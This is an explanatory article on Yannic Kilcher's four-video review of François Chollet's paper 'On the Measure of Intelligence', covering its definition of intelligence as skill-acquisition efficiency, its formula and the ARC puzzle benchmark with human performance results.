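# Yannic Kilcher's video review of François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence"

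## The four videos and their first argument, that skill is not intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It comes with a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), meant to test people and machines for this kind of intelligence. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, went through the paper in June and July 2020 in four videos totaling nearly two and a half hours.

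Kilcher's channel dates back to at least August 2017, when he posted commentaries on two reinforcement learning papers, according to a list of his videos on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. By mid-2020 he was posting almost every day, mostly one paper per video, with occasional tutorials and rants. One of his video titles mentions "trash code" he wrote during his PhD, and the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk lists him as Dr. Yannic Kilcher on a panel. He posted his first Chollet video four days after his review of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

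Chollet is best known to programmers for Keras, an open-source library for building neural networks. More than 2.5 million developers have adopted it, according to *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, which runs a contest around his puzzles. He trained as an engineer at ENSTA in Paris and wrote the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, according to the notes to an episode of the Mindscape Podcast. He worked at Google when he wrote the paper and was still there in 2024, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about the contest. The paper draws on psychology more than most machine learning work does, and Chollet named the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget as an early influence in an August 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Measures of Intelligence*.

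Chollet wanted a feedback signal, a way to tell whether one system is more intelligent than another, or than a person, so that researchers could see when they were making progress. The paper reviews a century of attempts by psychologists and AI researchers, proposes a formal definition of intelligence, derives guidelines for a good test from it, and presents ARC as a test built to those guidelines. Kilcher's four videos roughly follow that order.

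| Part | Date | Length | Chapter labelled as comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Foundations | 2 June 2020 | about 37 minutes | none |
| 2: Human Priors | 19 June 2020 | 30:50 | last 2:00, shared with the conclusion |
| 3: The Math | 26 June 2020 | 43:24 | none |
| 4: The ARC Challenge | 3 July 2020 | 33:56 | last 2:31 |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Resources*, a list of videos about the puzzles, gives the lengths and dates of Parts 2 to 4. It omits Part 1, whose date comes from Let's Play Index's entry for another Kilcher video, *Learning To Classify Images Without Labels (Paper Explained)*. The course directory Class Central lists the length and chapters of Part 1, and its page *On the Measure of Intelligence by François Chollet* lists the chapters of Part 3. Let's Play Index's *On the Measure of Intelligence by François Chollet* reproduces Kilcher's description and timings for Part 2, and the site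 has a matching entry for Part 4.

About four and a half of the 145 minutes are labeled as containing Kilcher's opinions. He may well have commented elsewhere in the four videos, but no transcript of them was available to check. Whispering-GPT's *yannic-kilcher-transcript* collects machine-made transcripts of 370 of his videos, but only its description was readable. The chapter titles show what Kilcher covered, the paper shows what Chollet argued, and the only available record of Kilcher's views is the few lines he wrote himself.

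### Why a field would want a measure

After its introduction, Part 1 covers the need for a measure. Chollet writes that AI researchers had promised human-like intelligence since the 1950s but had delivered systems that did one thing very well and broke when the situation changed a little. He partly blames measurement. Researchers make progress when they can state exactly what they want, which is easy for a narrow task. A team working on image recognition can check its error rate, for example, but there is no equivalent measure for "general intelligence".

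Dictionary definitions don't help with this, because nobody can compute anything from them. He is harsher about the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a machine. He thinks the test leaves defining intelligence to judges who have no definition either.

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that intelligence can be expressed as a number. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that two things can be comparable without being measurable. The ordering may be partial, so that in some pairs neither ranks above the other, or there may be no natural unit. Suppose one system learns languages quickly but never learns to find its way around a building, and another has the opposite profile. To rank them with a single score, someone has to decide how much each kind of task counts. Chollet accepts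 that someone must first fix the set of tasks, which he calls the scope, but this means that his score is always relative to that choice.

### Two pictures of the mind

In 2007, the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some seventy published definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet finds two ideas in this definition, skill in achieving goals and generality across environments. He connects them with two old and opposed views of the human mind, the subject of the chapter Kilcher calls "Nature vs nurture".

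Chollet argues that a collection of finished skills, however large, leaves out whatever produced them. People learn to drive cars and write software, though evolution did not equip them to do either. He is objecting to the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs that evolution put there, each good at its own job. On that view, AI research consists of writing such programs one after another. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in this spirit, as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them.

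The other picture is the blank slate, which goes back to John Locke. Alan Turing gave a version of it in 1950 when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Neural networks that start from random settings and learn everything from data fit this picture, and Chollet thinks their success made it popular again. But learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and people are clearly born with some. Infinitely many rules are consistent with any finite set of examples, so a learner that doesn't favor some of those rules has no reason to predict one thing over another.

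His own position lies between the two and comes from developmental psychology. He holds that humans start with a modest amount of innate knowledge and a strong ability to build on it. Innate knowledge is part of what the paper calls a system's priors, the relevant knowledge it has before it meets a task. If every learner starts with some knowledge, we need to know what it started with to judge how well it learns.

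### What a chess program's skill reveals

In the 1970s, many researchers saw chess as a test of machine intelligence because they thought playing it well required the whole of rational thought. Human players plan, evaluate positions, remember, and study their past games, and researchers expected a top-level machine to need most of these abilities. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. According to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about human cognition, and neither the machine nor its method carried over to much beyond similar board games.

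Critics of AI have a reputation for treating a task as a sign of intelligence until a computer does it, then saying it never required real thinking. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, which people now call the "AI effect", and it is a fair worry about Chollet too.

His reply is arguably the best part of the argument, and the rest depends on it.

People who play chess at a high level had to learn it, using abilities that would have served for many other things, so their skill is good evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning and put the results into the machine, so its skill isn't evidence that it is intelligent. Chollet says that inferring the machine's intelligence from its skill confuses a process with the artifact it produces, because the intelligence in the project belonged to the engineers. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate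 intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

The chess argument answers the charge of moving goalposts because it rules out every fixed task in advance as proof of intelligence, including tasks that no machine has yet managed. Intelligence can't be inferred from one skill or from a known list of skills. Skill can still be evidence, however. If a system does well at thousands of tasks that its makers never thought of, learning becomes a better explanation than preparation.

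The argument also doesn't prove Chollet's own definition. Someone could accept everything about Deep Blue and still hold that intelligence includes more than learning efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, takes roughly this position. One speaker doubts that such a broad notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but concedes that this efficiency is hard to deny as one manifestation of intelligence.

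Chollet has continued to make this argument. In February 2024 he applied it to large language models, saying that memorization can be very useful for known tasks and works as long as there is nothing new to adapt to. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark on his blog.

No comment by Kilcher on this part of the paper is on record. The nearest is his description of a different video, from 20 May 2020, about a study of the prior knowledge that people bring to video games. In that description, preserved in the Hugging Face list, he suggests that humans may be so good at these games because many of them were designed with humans in mind. This resembles the chess point, since it explains a high score partly by what the player brought to the game.

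### From no generalization to extreme generalization

Chollet proposes measuring generalization instead of skill. He defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered, and he distinguishes four degrees of it.

The lowest level of the scale is no generalization at all. For a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position, no situation is new. The same is true of a sorting algorithm that mathematicians have proved correct for all lists. Both do their jobs perfectly, but neither job involves uncertainty, so there is nothing to generalize to.

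Local generalization, or robustness, means handling new cases of a familiar kind. An image classifier does this when it trains on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts photographs it has not seen. The new photographs come from the same source as the training examples, which cover that source densely. Chollet says that machine learning research had focused on this level for most of its history.

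Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the designers could not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere a person could and a robot that can make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot's designers could not plan for every kitchen, since the mugs might be behind the cereal or the coffee machine might be an unfamiliar make. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of this level.

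Extreme generalization is the ability to take on new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. His example is humans, and perhaps some other animals. Humans learned to fly aircraft, for instance, although they evolved to travel on foot.

Another distinction, which applies to all four levels, is whether a situation is new only to the system or also to its developers. If the developers knew what was coming, they could write the answer in, and the system would appear to adapt when it was only using the answer they gave it. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalization, where the situation is new to both the system and its developers.

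### What the IQ testers already knew

Psychologists have also spent over a century trying to measure something that no single task shows. The last chapter before Part 1's conclusion covers what AI researchers might learn from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. The field took its modern form in the early 1900s, when Alfred Binet devised tests to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help.

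Psychometricians infer abilities from patterns in people's scores on a battery of different tasks. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and from that correlation they infer a general factor, *g*, with broad abilities such as spatial reasoning below it and particular skills at the bottom. Chollet matches his own levels to this hierarchy, with extreme generalization corresponding to the general factor, broad generalization to the broad abilities, and local generalization to the particular skills.

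The tasks in the battery must also be new to the person taking it. If someone has practised the same puzzles for a month, a high score is weak evidence of their ability. Most AI benchmarks had lacked this requirement. Even those that combined many tasks, such as collections of Atari games or language exercises, used tasks that were published beforehand, and developers routinely trained their systems on them. Chollet argues that adding more tasks does not solve the problem as long as everyone can prepare for each one.

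He also adopts psychologists' standards for a good test. A reliable test gives about the same result when the same subject takes it again. A valid test measures what its makers think it measures, so its score predicts something outside the test. Everyone takes a standardized test under the same conditions and is scored the same way. A test should also be free of bias. For example, a reasoning test in English would be biased if people scored lower because they speak another language at home.

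Researchers have tried giving machines IQ tests, but these have the same problem as chess, because a programmer who knows what the questions look like can write a program for that type of question. Tests for humans can leave many assumptions unstated because everybody who takes them has a human brain and something like a human upbringing. With a machine, the testers have to find out what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

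### Legg and Hutter's case for counting results

Legg and Hutter gave their one-sentence definition a mathematical form, and it is the most serious rival to Chollet's in the literature he discusses. For an agent π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The factor in front gives simple environments more weight: one that takes a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.

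The definition has several strengths. It needs no human judge or list of human pastimes, so it applies to a mouse or a piece of software as readily as to a person. It also gives Deep Blue a tiny total score, because a chess machine collects reward in chess and almost none anywhere else. Learning counts too, at least indirectly, because the agent does not know at the start which environment it is in and can lose reward if it takes too long to find out. Adding up results across many environments also makes sense for anyone who mainly wants to know what a machine can get done.

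Chollet objects to the aim of defining intelligence universally. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, and infers that an ability is only ever general relative to some range of tasks. This argument has limited force against Legg and Hutter, because the theorem weights all problems equally while their formula favors simple environments, so some agents can score higher than others. But favoring simple environments is itself a choice of range, and it may not match the range people care about. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment.

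The deeper disagreement is about where the skill comes from. The weights shrink so fast that a finite list of environments accounts for nearly all of the total, so a designer could in principle give an agent a good strategy for each one. That agent would have little to learn beyond recognising which environment it was in, and it could score as high as an agent that had worked out every strategy for itself. Chollet would call the agent that worked out its own strategies more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks the two equal, and they could reasonably ask why an agent that succeeds almost everywhere should score lower because it was well prepared. The chess argument doesn't settle this, because Deep Blue failed almost everywhere. The answer depends on whether "intelligence" should mean what a system can do now or how well it would handle something nobody had prepared it for.

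## How priors and experience enter the definition

Under Chollet's definition, a system's priors and experience count against its intelligence score. Part 2 of Kilcher's review covers the reasons, and Part 3 works through the formula that determines how much they count. In his description of Part 2, which Let's Play Index preserves, Kilcher writes that the priors built into humans will form the basis for comparing human and machine intelligence. His own opinion of the idea or the formula is not on record.

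### Buying skill

"Buying Skill with Data and Priors" is the longest chapter of Part 2, at nearly seven minutes. Chollet (2019) argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as high as they like without making it any better at learning. They can write the knowledge in by hand, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or train the system on large amounts of data.

A machine could play a video game using a huge table of recorded moments, each with the move a good player made. It looks up the recorded moment most like the current one and copies the move. With enough recordings there is nearly always a close match, and the machine plays well. But if the game's makers change the rules, it has no other way to choose a move. The machine never generalized very far, because the recordings already covered almost everything it would meet.

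Real systems learn more than a lookup table, but data can still account for much of their skill. OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of the team game Dota 2. Professional players have had a few years of play at most, as the 2022 blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out. People found ways to beat the system after a few days of practice against it.

To compare two systems fairly, Chollet would choose ones that start with similar knowledge and give them a similar amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for. The more intelligent system is the one that ends up more skilled. ARC Prize still uses this definition, along with the argument that skill can come from extensive prior knowledge or training rather than intelligence, and it describes AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

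### Why the tasks are human ones

Learning efficiency still has to be measured over a range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the range that matters to people. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Some people are fitter than others across many sports, so general fitness exists, but only for the kind of life a human body can lead. According to the 2022 notes, every human would score zero if fitness meant performance at a random spot in the solar system.

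The mind has similar limits. People navigate well in two and three dimensions but poorly in four. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are about equally hard for a computer. Chollet infers that human intelligence is specialized, and that a test of "universal" intelligence would not help us recognize it.

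This is partly a practical choice, because researchers want to compare machines with people and can only do that on tasks people can attempt. ARC Prize has kept to it. Greg Kamradt, in *Measuring AGI*, a talk he gave as president of the ARC Prize Foundation, argued for measuring how efficiently systems pick up unfamiliar skills relative to humans, and took questions on why the benchmark excludes tasks beyond human ability. As a result, the measure could miss a machine that learned very efficiently in an area where people can't learn at all.

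### What people start with

To compare machines with people, test designers need to know what people bring to the test. Chollet sorts innate human priors into three kinds and treats them differently.

Some priors are reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, and Chollet sets these aside as too tied to the human body. Others shape how people learn, such as the expectation that events have causes or that complicated things are made of simpler parts. He doesn't want to correct for these because he regards them as part of intelligence. A fair comparison does have to control for the third kind, innate knowledge about the world. A machine without it would be at a disadvantage on human tasks, and one with much more of it would have an unfair advantage.

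Chollet takes his list of this knowledge from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues developed largely from studies of infants. The theory has four parts. People expect the world to contain objects that hold together when they move, don't pop in and out of existence, and affect each other only through contact. They also expect some objects to be agents with goals. If one dot on a screen follows another, viewers tend to see a chase. People also have an innate sense of small numbers, which lets them compare, add and subtract small quantities they see or hear. The last part is elementary geometry, which covers distance, direction, and whether something is inside or outside something else.

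The list excludes reading, written arithmetic and knowledge of what a traffic light means, because people learn these. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled what is innate, and he uses core knowledge as a reasonable working list. The 2022 notes express doubt that an AI system needs priors close to human ones. That may be right as advice for engineers, but it doesn't affect the comparison between humans and AI systems, because a test can compare them fairly only if its designers know what priors each started with.

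### Measuring what the training leaves open

Part 3 begins with a diagram of a task, an intelligent system and a skill program. The intelligent system writes the skill program, and the program performs the task. In the chess case, the engineers were the intelligent system and Deep Blue was the skill program.

During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task returns feedback, which the system uses to update itself and write a better program. Chollet calls this sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum, C. During evaluation, the final program responds to new situations without the system's help. The measurer sets a threshold θ, the level of skill that counts as good enough.

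Chollet quantifies knowledge with algorithmic complexity, the shortest-program length from Legg and Hutter's formula, and writes it H(s) for a string s. A million zeros have a tiny H because "print a million zeros" is a short program. A million random coin flips have an H of about a million bits because the shortest program has to list them. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given r as input, so it measures how much information someone who already has r still needs to produce s.

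Now let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold θ in evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalization difficulty is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the solution that TrainSol leaves undetermined. (Chollet's wording describes it as how much of the solution the training program "explains", which is the opposite of what the formula computes.)

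A system could be trained to tell leap years from ordinary ones using only years between 1901 and 2099. The shortest program that classifies all the training years correctly checks whether the year is divisible by four. In evaluation, that program would misclassify 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The task's difficulty, in Chollet's sense, comes from the part of the full rule that deals with centuries. Including 1900 in the training years would lower that difficulty.

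One question in the 2022 notes is why the shortest program wouldn't be the best one, as a preference for simple explanations would suggest. Chollet's answer is that the shortest program for the past leaves out any information the past didn't require, some of which may be useful later. For example, if each training year came with an almanac page that mentioned the century rule, a learner could remember the rule, but the shortest training program would omit it because dividing by four already gives every training answer. Another possible answer in the notes is that, with only a few examples, a program that hard-codes exceptions can be shorter than one that captures the real rule.

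### Why the developer has to be in the formula

GD as it stands does not account for what the developers built into the system beforehand, so a system with the century rule written in would get credit for a difficulty it never faced.

Chollet closes the loophole by adding the system's initial state, IS_0, to what is given:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS_0) / H(Sol)

Developer-aware generalization difficulty does not count anything the developers supplied as undetermined. If they supplied the whole solution, the difficulty is zero.

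He measures priors and experience in the same units. Priors are the share of the solution that the initial state already accounts for:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS_0)] / H(Sol)

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts. For example, storing an encyclopedia in a chess program adds nothing to its priors for chess unless some of the content is useful for chess.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training, added up step by step:

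E = Σ [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

Here IS_t is the system at step t, and data_t is the situation, response and feedback at that step. Each term measures how much the new data would narrow down the solution, given the current system. Repeated information adds nothing if the system has already learned it, but counts again if it hasn't. A slow learner can therefore accumulate more experience than a quick one from identical data.

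The full measure of a system's intelligence is then

I = Avg over T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ over C ( P_C · GD / (P + E) ) ]

The formula averages over every task T in the scope. ω_T is the value the measurer places on reaching the threshold θ_T at that task. The sum covers only the curricula that get the system to the threshold, and P_C is the probability of each one, so a system that succeeds with only half of a set of equally likely curricula gets credit for only that half. In a second version, Chollet replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

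### A worked example

Suppose there is one task and one curriculum, with ω_T, θ_T and P_C all equal to 1, and that the shortest solution takes 100 bits. For both systems A and B, the initial state accounts for 10 of those bits and the training solution for another 30, which leaves 60 undetermined and gives a difficulty of 0.6.

The curriculum presents the same 30 relevant bits three times. System A absorbs them all the first time, so its experience is 30 bits. System B absorbs 10 bits the first time, none the second time and the remaining 20 the third time. The bits still new to it at each showing add up to 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 bits of experience. Both systems end up with the same skill. The third system has the complete solution built in from the start.

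| System | Priors | Experience | Undetermined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick learner | 10 bits | 30 bits | 60 bits | 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 |
| B, slow learner | 10 bits | 70 bits | 60 bits | 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75 |
| Hard-coded | 100 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 / (1 + 0) = 0 |

Without the developer-aware correction, 70 bits would count as undetermined, because the training solution alone supplies 30. The hard-coded system, which has learned nothing, would then score 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, almost as much as B gets with the correction.

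Prior knowledge lowers the score in two ways. If A has another 30 bits of priors, drawn from the part that had been undetermined, the denominator rises to 0.7 and the numerator falls to 0.3. Its score drops from 1.5 to about 0.43, though it learns just as quickly as before. This is a problem when the knowledge was gained by learning. According to the 2022 notes, someone who has played a hundred shooting games picks up the next one fast, and most people would call that a sign of intelligence. If measurement starts at game 101, the formula treats the first hundred games as priors. Chollet's best defense is to choose tasks for which core knowledge is enough, so that a lifetime of other learning gives little direct help.

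A's priors and experience total 40 bits, too few to determine the shortest solution, which is 100 bits long. Unless A got lucky, it must have reached the threshold with a different, longer program. A system that worked out the shortest solution without guessing would need at least 100 bits in total, so it could never score above 1. The definition can therefore favor a system that finds an adequate program over one that finds the shortest.

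### Objections to the formula

Generalization difficulty is impossible to calculate, as the 2022 notes suggest. Suppose a program could compute H for any string. A short program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose H is above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's H being above a million.

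Chollet accepts this and suggests using a computable approximation. That would be hard to do well. Compression software gives an upper limit on H, because a compressed file and its decompressor together describe the original, but upper limits on a fraction's numerator and denominator don't limit the fraction. Someone would also have to find the shortest solution to the task, or something close to it. The choice of programming language can also shift H by a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a solution of a billion bits but could be larger than a solution of a hundred.

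Four years later, in a research talk on *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), Akhilan Boopathy, then a graduate student at MIT, said that it remained challenging to quantify the generalization difficulty of machine learning benchmarks. Boopathy proposed measuring the information needed to generalize well on a task minus the information that the data provides. This resembles Chollet's quantity but does not use the shortest program. Chollet's own test has no figure for generalization difficulty, which he lists among its weaknesses. In practice, Chollet's formula is a guide for people who design tests, and nobody can use it to score a system directly.

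Another complaint is that the measurer picks the tasks and the weights. The February 2020 blog post *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* calls both choices subjective, though its author mostly approves. Chollet agrees and says this subjectivity ties the measure to human concerns. That reply is fair but limited, because two careful measurers could still rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and the formula would not show which of them was right.

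The notes also object to the idea of priors, on the grounds that human minds don't really work with them. This objection seems to take the word in its statistical sense, as probabilities that a learner holds before seeing the data. Chollet's P measures only how much shorter a description of the solution becomes once the initial system is available, which implies nothing about how a mind works.

One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. The formula measures efficiency with information and has no term for computation. A system that tried a trillion candidate programs for each task could score the same as one that found the right program in a minute, provided that both used the same priors and data. Chollet says that one could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk, but he left them out because he considered efficiency with information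 the most useful focus for AI research at the time.

### What an ideal benchmark needs

Near the end of Part 3, Kilcher covers the requirements for an ideal benchmark that Chollet draws from these ideas, including validity and reliability, two standards from psychology. The benchmark's makers should check its validity by comparing scores with success at real-world tasks, and it should stay reliable even if it includes some random elements.

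The formula also implies that the evaluation must test developer-aware generalization. If the test's makers can't calculate generalization difficulty, they should at least say which level of generalization they want to test. This makes it easier to spot shortcuts, such as an image classifier recognizing animals by the texture of their fur.

The test's makers also have to limit experience. Chollet advises against any task for which developers can generate new data at will. This rules out most video games, since a program can play them around the clock. Ideally, nobody could practice for the test at all.

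Finally, a test's makers should list every prior it assumes. Most AI benchmarks left theirs unstated, and a hidden assumption can favor people, as when a puzzle depends on knowing what an arrow means, or machines, as when it depends on exact recall of long numbers. To be fair to both, Chollet wants tests to assume only what humans start with and to require no more practice or training data than a person could get through.

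## The ARC puzzles as a test of the definition

Part 4 of Kilcher's review covers the ARC puzzles. In his description of the video, which Let's Play Index reproduces, Kilcher calls them 1,000 tasks that test rapid generalization from human core knowledge, such as "object-ness", symmetry and navigation.

### What a task consists of

An ARC task is a puzzle about colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, about three on average, each showing an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then has to produce the output for a test input (a few tasks have two or three). Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors.

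The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s in which people pick the piece that completes a pattern. Raven's test offers a few answers to choose from, so guessing sometimes works. In ARC, the solver chooses the answer's height and width and then colors every cell. Even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so blind guessing almost never works. Chollet allows three attempts at each test input, and after each one the solver learns only whether it was right. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The score is the share of tasks solved.

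Chollet put 400 tasks in a training set, which shows developers what the puzzles look like. Another 400 form a public evaluation set, and he kept the last 200 private for scoring contest entries. No task appears in more than one set. The contest rules have since changed slightly. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) describes two guesses per task and 100 private tasks.

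### A puzzle about contact

Kilcher's longest chapter, at eleven minutes, covers the priors that ARC assumes, with examples. In one of the paper's puzzles, each input shows a red shape and a small blue square some distance apart. In each output, the blue square is in the same place and the red shape is right next to it.

Any one of these pairs fits several rules. The red shape might always move a fixed number of cells, or always end up in a certain row. The other pairs rule these out, because the shape travels a different distance or in a different direction. In every pair, the red shape moves straight toward the blue square until the two touch. The solver applies this rule to the test input and draws the result.

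This puzzle relies on core knowledge about objects. The solver has to see the red cells as one thing that keeps its shape when it moves and stops on contact. People do this without noticing. When a program receives the grid as a table of numbers, nothing leads it to treat neighboring 2s as an object unless its developers built that in or it learned to in training. The solver also has to infer the movement, since the two grids are still pictures. Chollet notes that people can read many of the grid pairs as the start and end of a process, sometimes one with a goal.

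Other puzzles in the paper involve finding the shape that appears most often, completing a symmetrical pattern, or extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. ARC has no words or pictures of real objects, and its quantities stay below about ten.

### How the score relates to the formula

Chollet tried to control priors by listing the ones he assumed, and to control experience by giving everyone the same few demonstrations. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who figured out how a puzzle-generating program worked could solve every puzzle it made. He kept one set of puzzles private so that developers couldn't write the answers into their programs.

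These controls matter because nothing in the scoring corrects for priors or experience. Suppose that every weight and threshold in Chollet's formula is 1, and that the only curriculum for each task is its set of demonstrations. Over N tasks, a system's intelligence is then

I = (1/N) · Σ over solved tasks ( GD / (P + E) )

If GD / (P + E) were the same for every task and system, the intelligence score I would be proportional to the share of tasks solved, which is what ARC reports. If it varies, ARC and the formula can rank systems differently. In Part 3's worked example, a quick learner scored 1.5 on a task, and the same learner with 30 more bits of priors scored about 0.43. Suppose they get these scores on each ARC task they solve, and the first solves 40% of the tasks and the second 90%. The second does much better on ARC, but its score under the formula is 0.39, compared with 0.60 for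 the first.

A developer could supply such priors by training a system on thousands of ARC-like puzzles. Chollet hoped to prevent this by choosing tasks that would be hard to generate new data for. Researchers have since written re-arc, a set of programs that generate new examples of the training tasks.

Neither the score nor the formula accounts for computing power, either. OpenAI's o3 model solved 82.8% of the public puzzles for $6,677 and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computing (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). ARC Prize deals with this by capping the computing that entrants may use.

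### The solver Chollet imagined

Chollet thought no machine learning method of 2019 was suited to ARC. He suggested treating it as program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, in this case the demonstration pairs. Kilcher spends more than six minutes on the solver Chollet sketches.

Its developers would first design a small programming language for grids. The basic operations would come from core knowledge, such as finding objects, counting them, reflecting a shape, or moving one thing until it touches another. The language would have to be able to express the solution to any ARC task, including the hidden ones. That is difficult because Chollet deliberately did not formally define the range of possible tasks. He considered designing such a language critical to progress on general AI.

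The solver combines operations into programs and keeps those that turn every demonstration input into its output. One program for the contact puzzle would find the red object, find the blue object, and move the red one toward the blue one until they touch. Longer programs are harder to find because the number of candidates grows so fast. With 50 operations, there are 125,000 sequences of three but more than 15 billion sequences of six. Chollet therefore wants the solver to reuse pieces of programs that worked on earlier puzzles, which makes the sequences shorter.

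Several programs may fit the demonstrations, so the solver has to rank them. It could prefer simple programs, or ones that resemble solutions to the training tasks. Chollet doesn't expect the simplest matching program to do well on the test input, just as the shortest rule for the leap years from 1901 to 2099 gives the wrong answer for 1900.

Finally, the solver runs its three best programs on the test input and submits the three grids, one for each attempt.

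Entrants in an early ARC contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, built systems much like this. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* describes entrants writing their own languages based on the priors and then searching quickly for programs. It criticizes this approach as defeating the purpose of generalization, since the work went into engineering and produced no major new solutions. The criticism is only partly fair, because Chollet wanted developers to build in core knowledge, which people also start with. But an entrant who has studied hundreds of public puzzles will probably also write operations that suit those puzzles, and the score doesn't show how much those operations contributed.

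A project at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines kept closer to the sketch. *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC* describes core-knowledge priors built as separate modules, with a neural network guiding the search for combinations of them. The researchers were extending the search to work backward from the output grid as well as forward from the input.

### What a solution would show

Chollet predicted that a few demonstrations would be enough to program a human-level ARC solver to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through new problems without relying on learned knowledge). He also thought such a solver would be useful on roughly the problems people care about and would behave as they expect, because it would start from the same knowledge as people.

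His evidence is that IQ tests, which ARC resembles, predict how well people do at other mental tasks. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that chess skill is evidence of intelligence in people but not in Deep Blue. ARC is better evidence than chess because its hidden tasks make it harder to prepare answers. But a machine that solves the puzzles in a different way than people do may lack the other abilities that tend to accompany this skill in people.

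Chollet called his claims highly speculative and compared them to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad progress in AI. He wrote that an unforeseen shortcut could make his claims wrong in the same way. According to a forum summary of one of his later talks, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with Francois Chollet* (2025), a high score doesn't show that a system is an AGI, and the puzzles are meant to measure incremental progress.

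### How well people do

In the paper, Chollet wrote that people seemed able to solve most tasks on the first try without practice, but he had little data. For each task, at least one of three people with high IQs had found the answer, which shows that the tasks can be solved but not how well a typical person would do. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reported the first behavioral study, on 40 of the training tasks. Participants solved 83.8% on average.

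No one had tested people on the evaluation tasks until LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gathered data on all 800 public tasks for *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $10 each. Most participants completed a tutorial and a short quiz, then got five random tasks with three attempts at each. About ten to twelve people tried each task.

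| Result | Training set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Solved within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Solved within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for three attempts, allowing for dropouts | 73.3–77.2% | 55.9–68.9% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Chollet's claim holds for the training tasks but narrowly fails for the evaluation tasks, where people got just under half right on the first attempt. A third of participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

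About a quarter of the people assigned evaluation tasks left before finishing, compared with 11% of those assigned training tasks. If those who left were struggling, the averages are too high. LeGris and colleagues got their lower figures by counting the missing tasks as failures and their upper figures by counting them as successes. They regard both assumptions as unrealistic.

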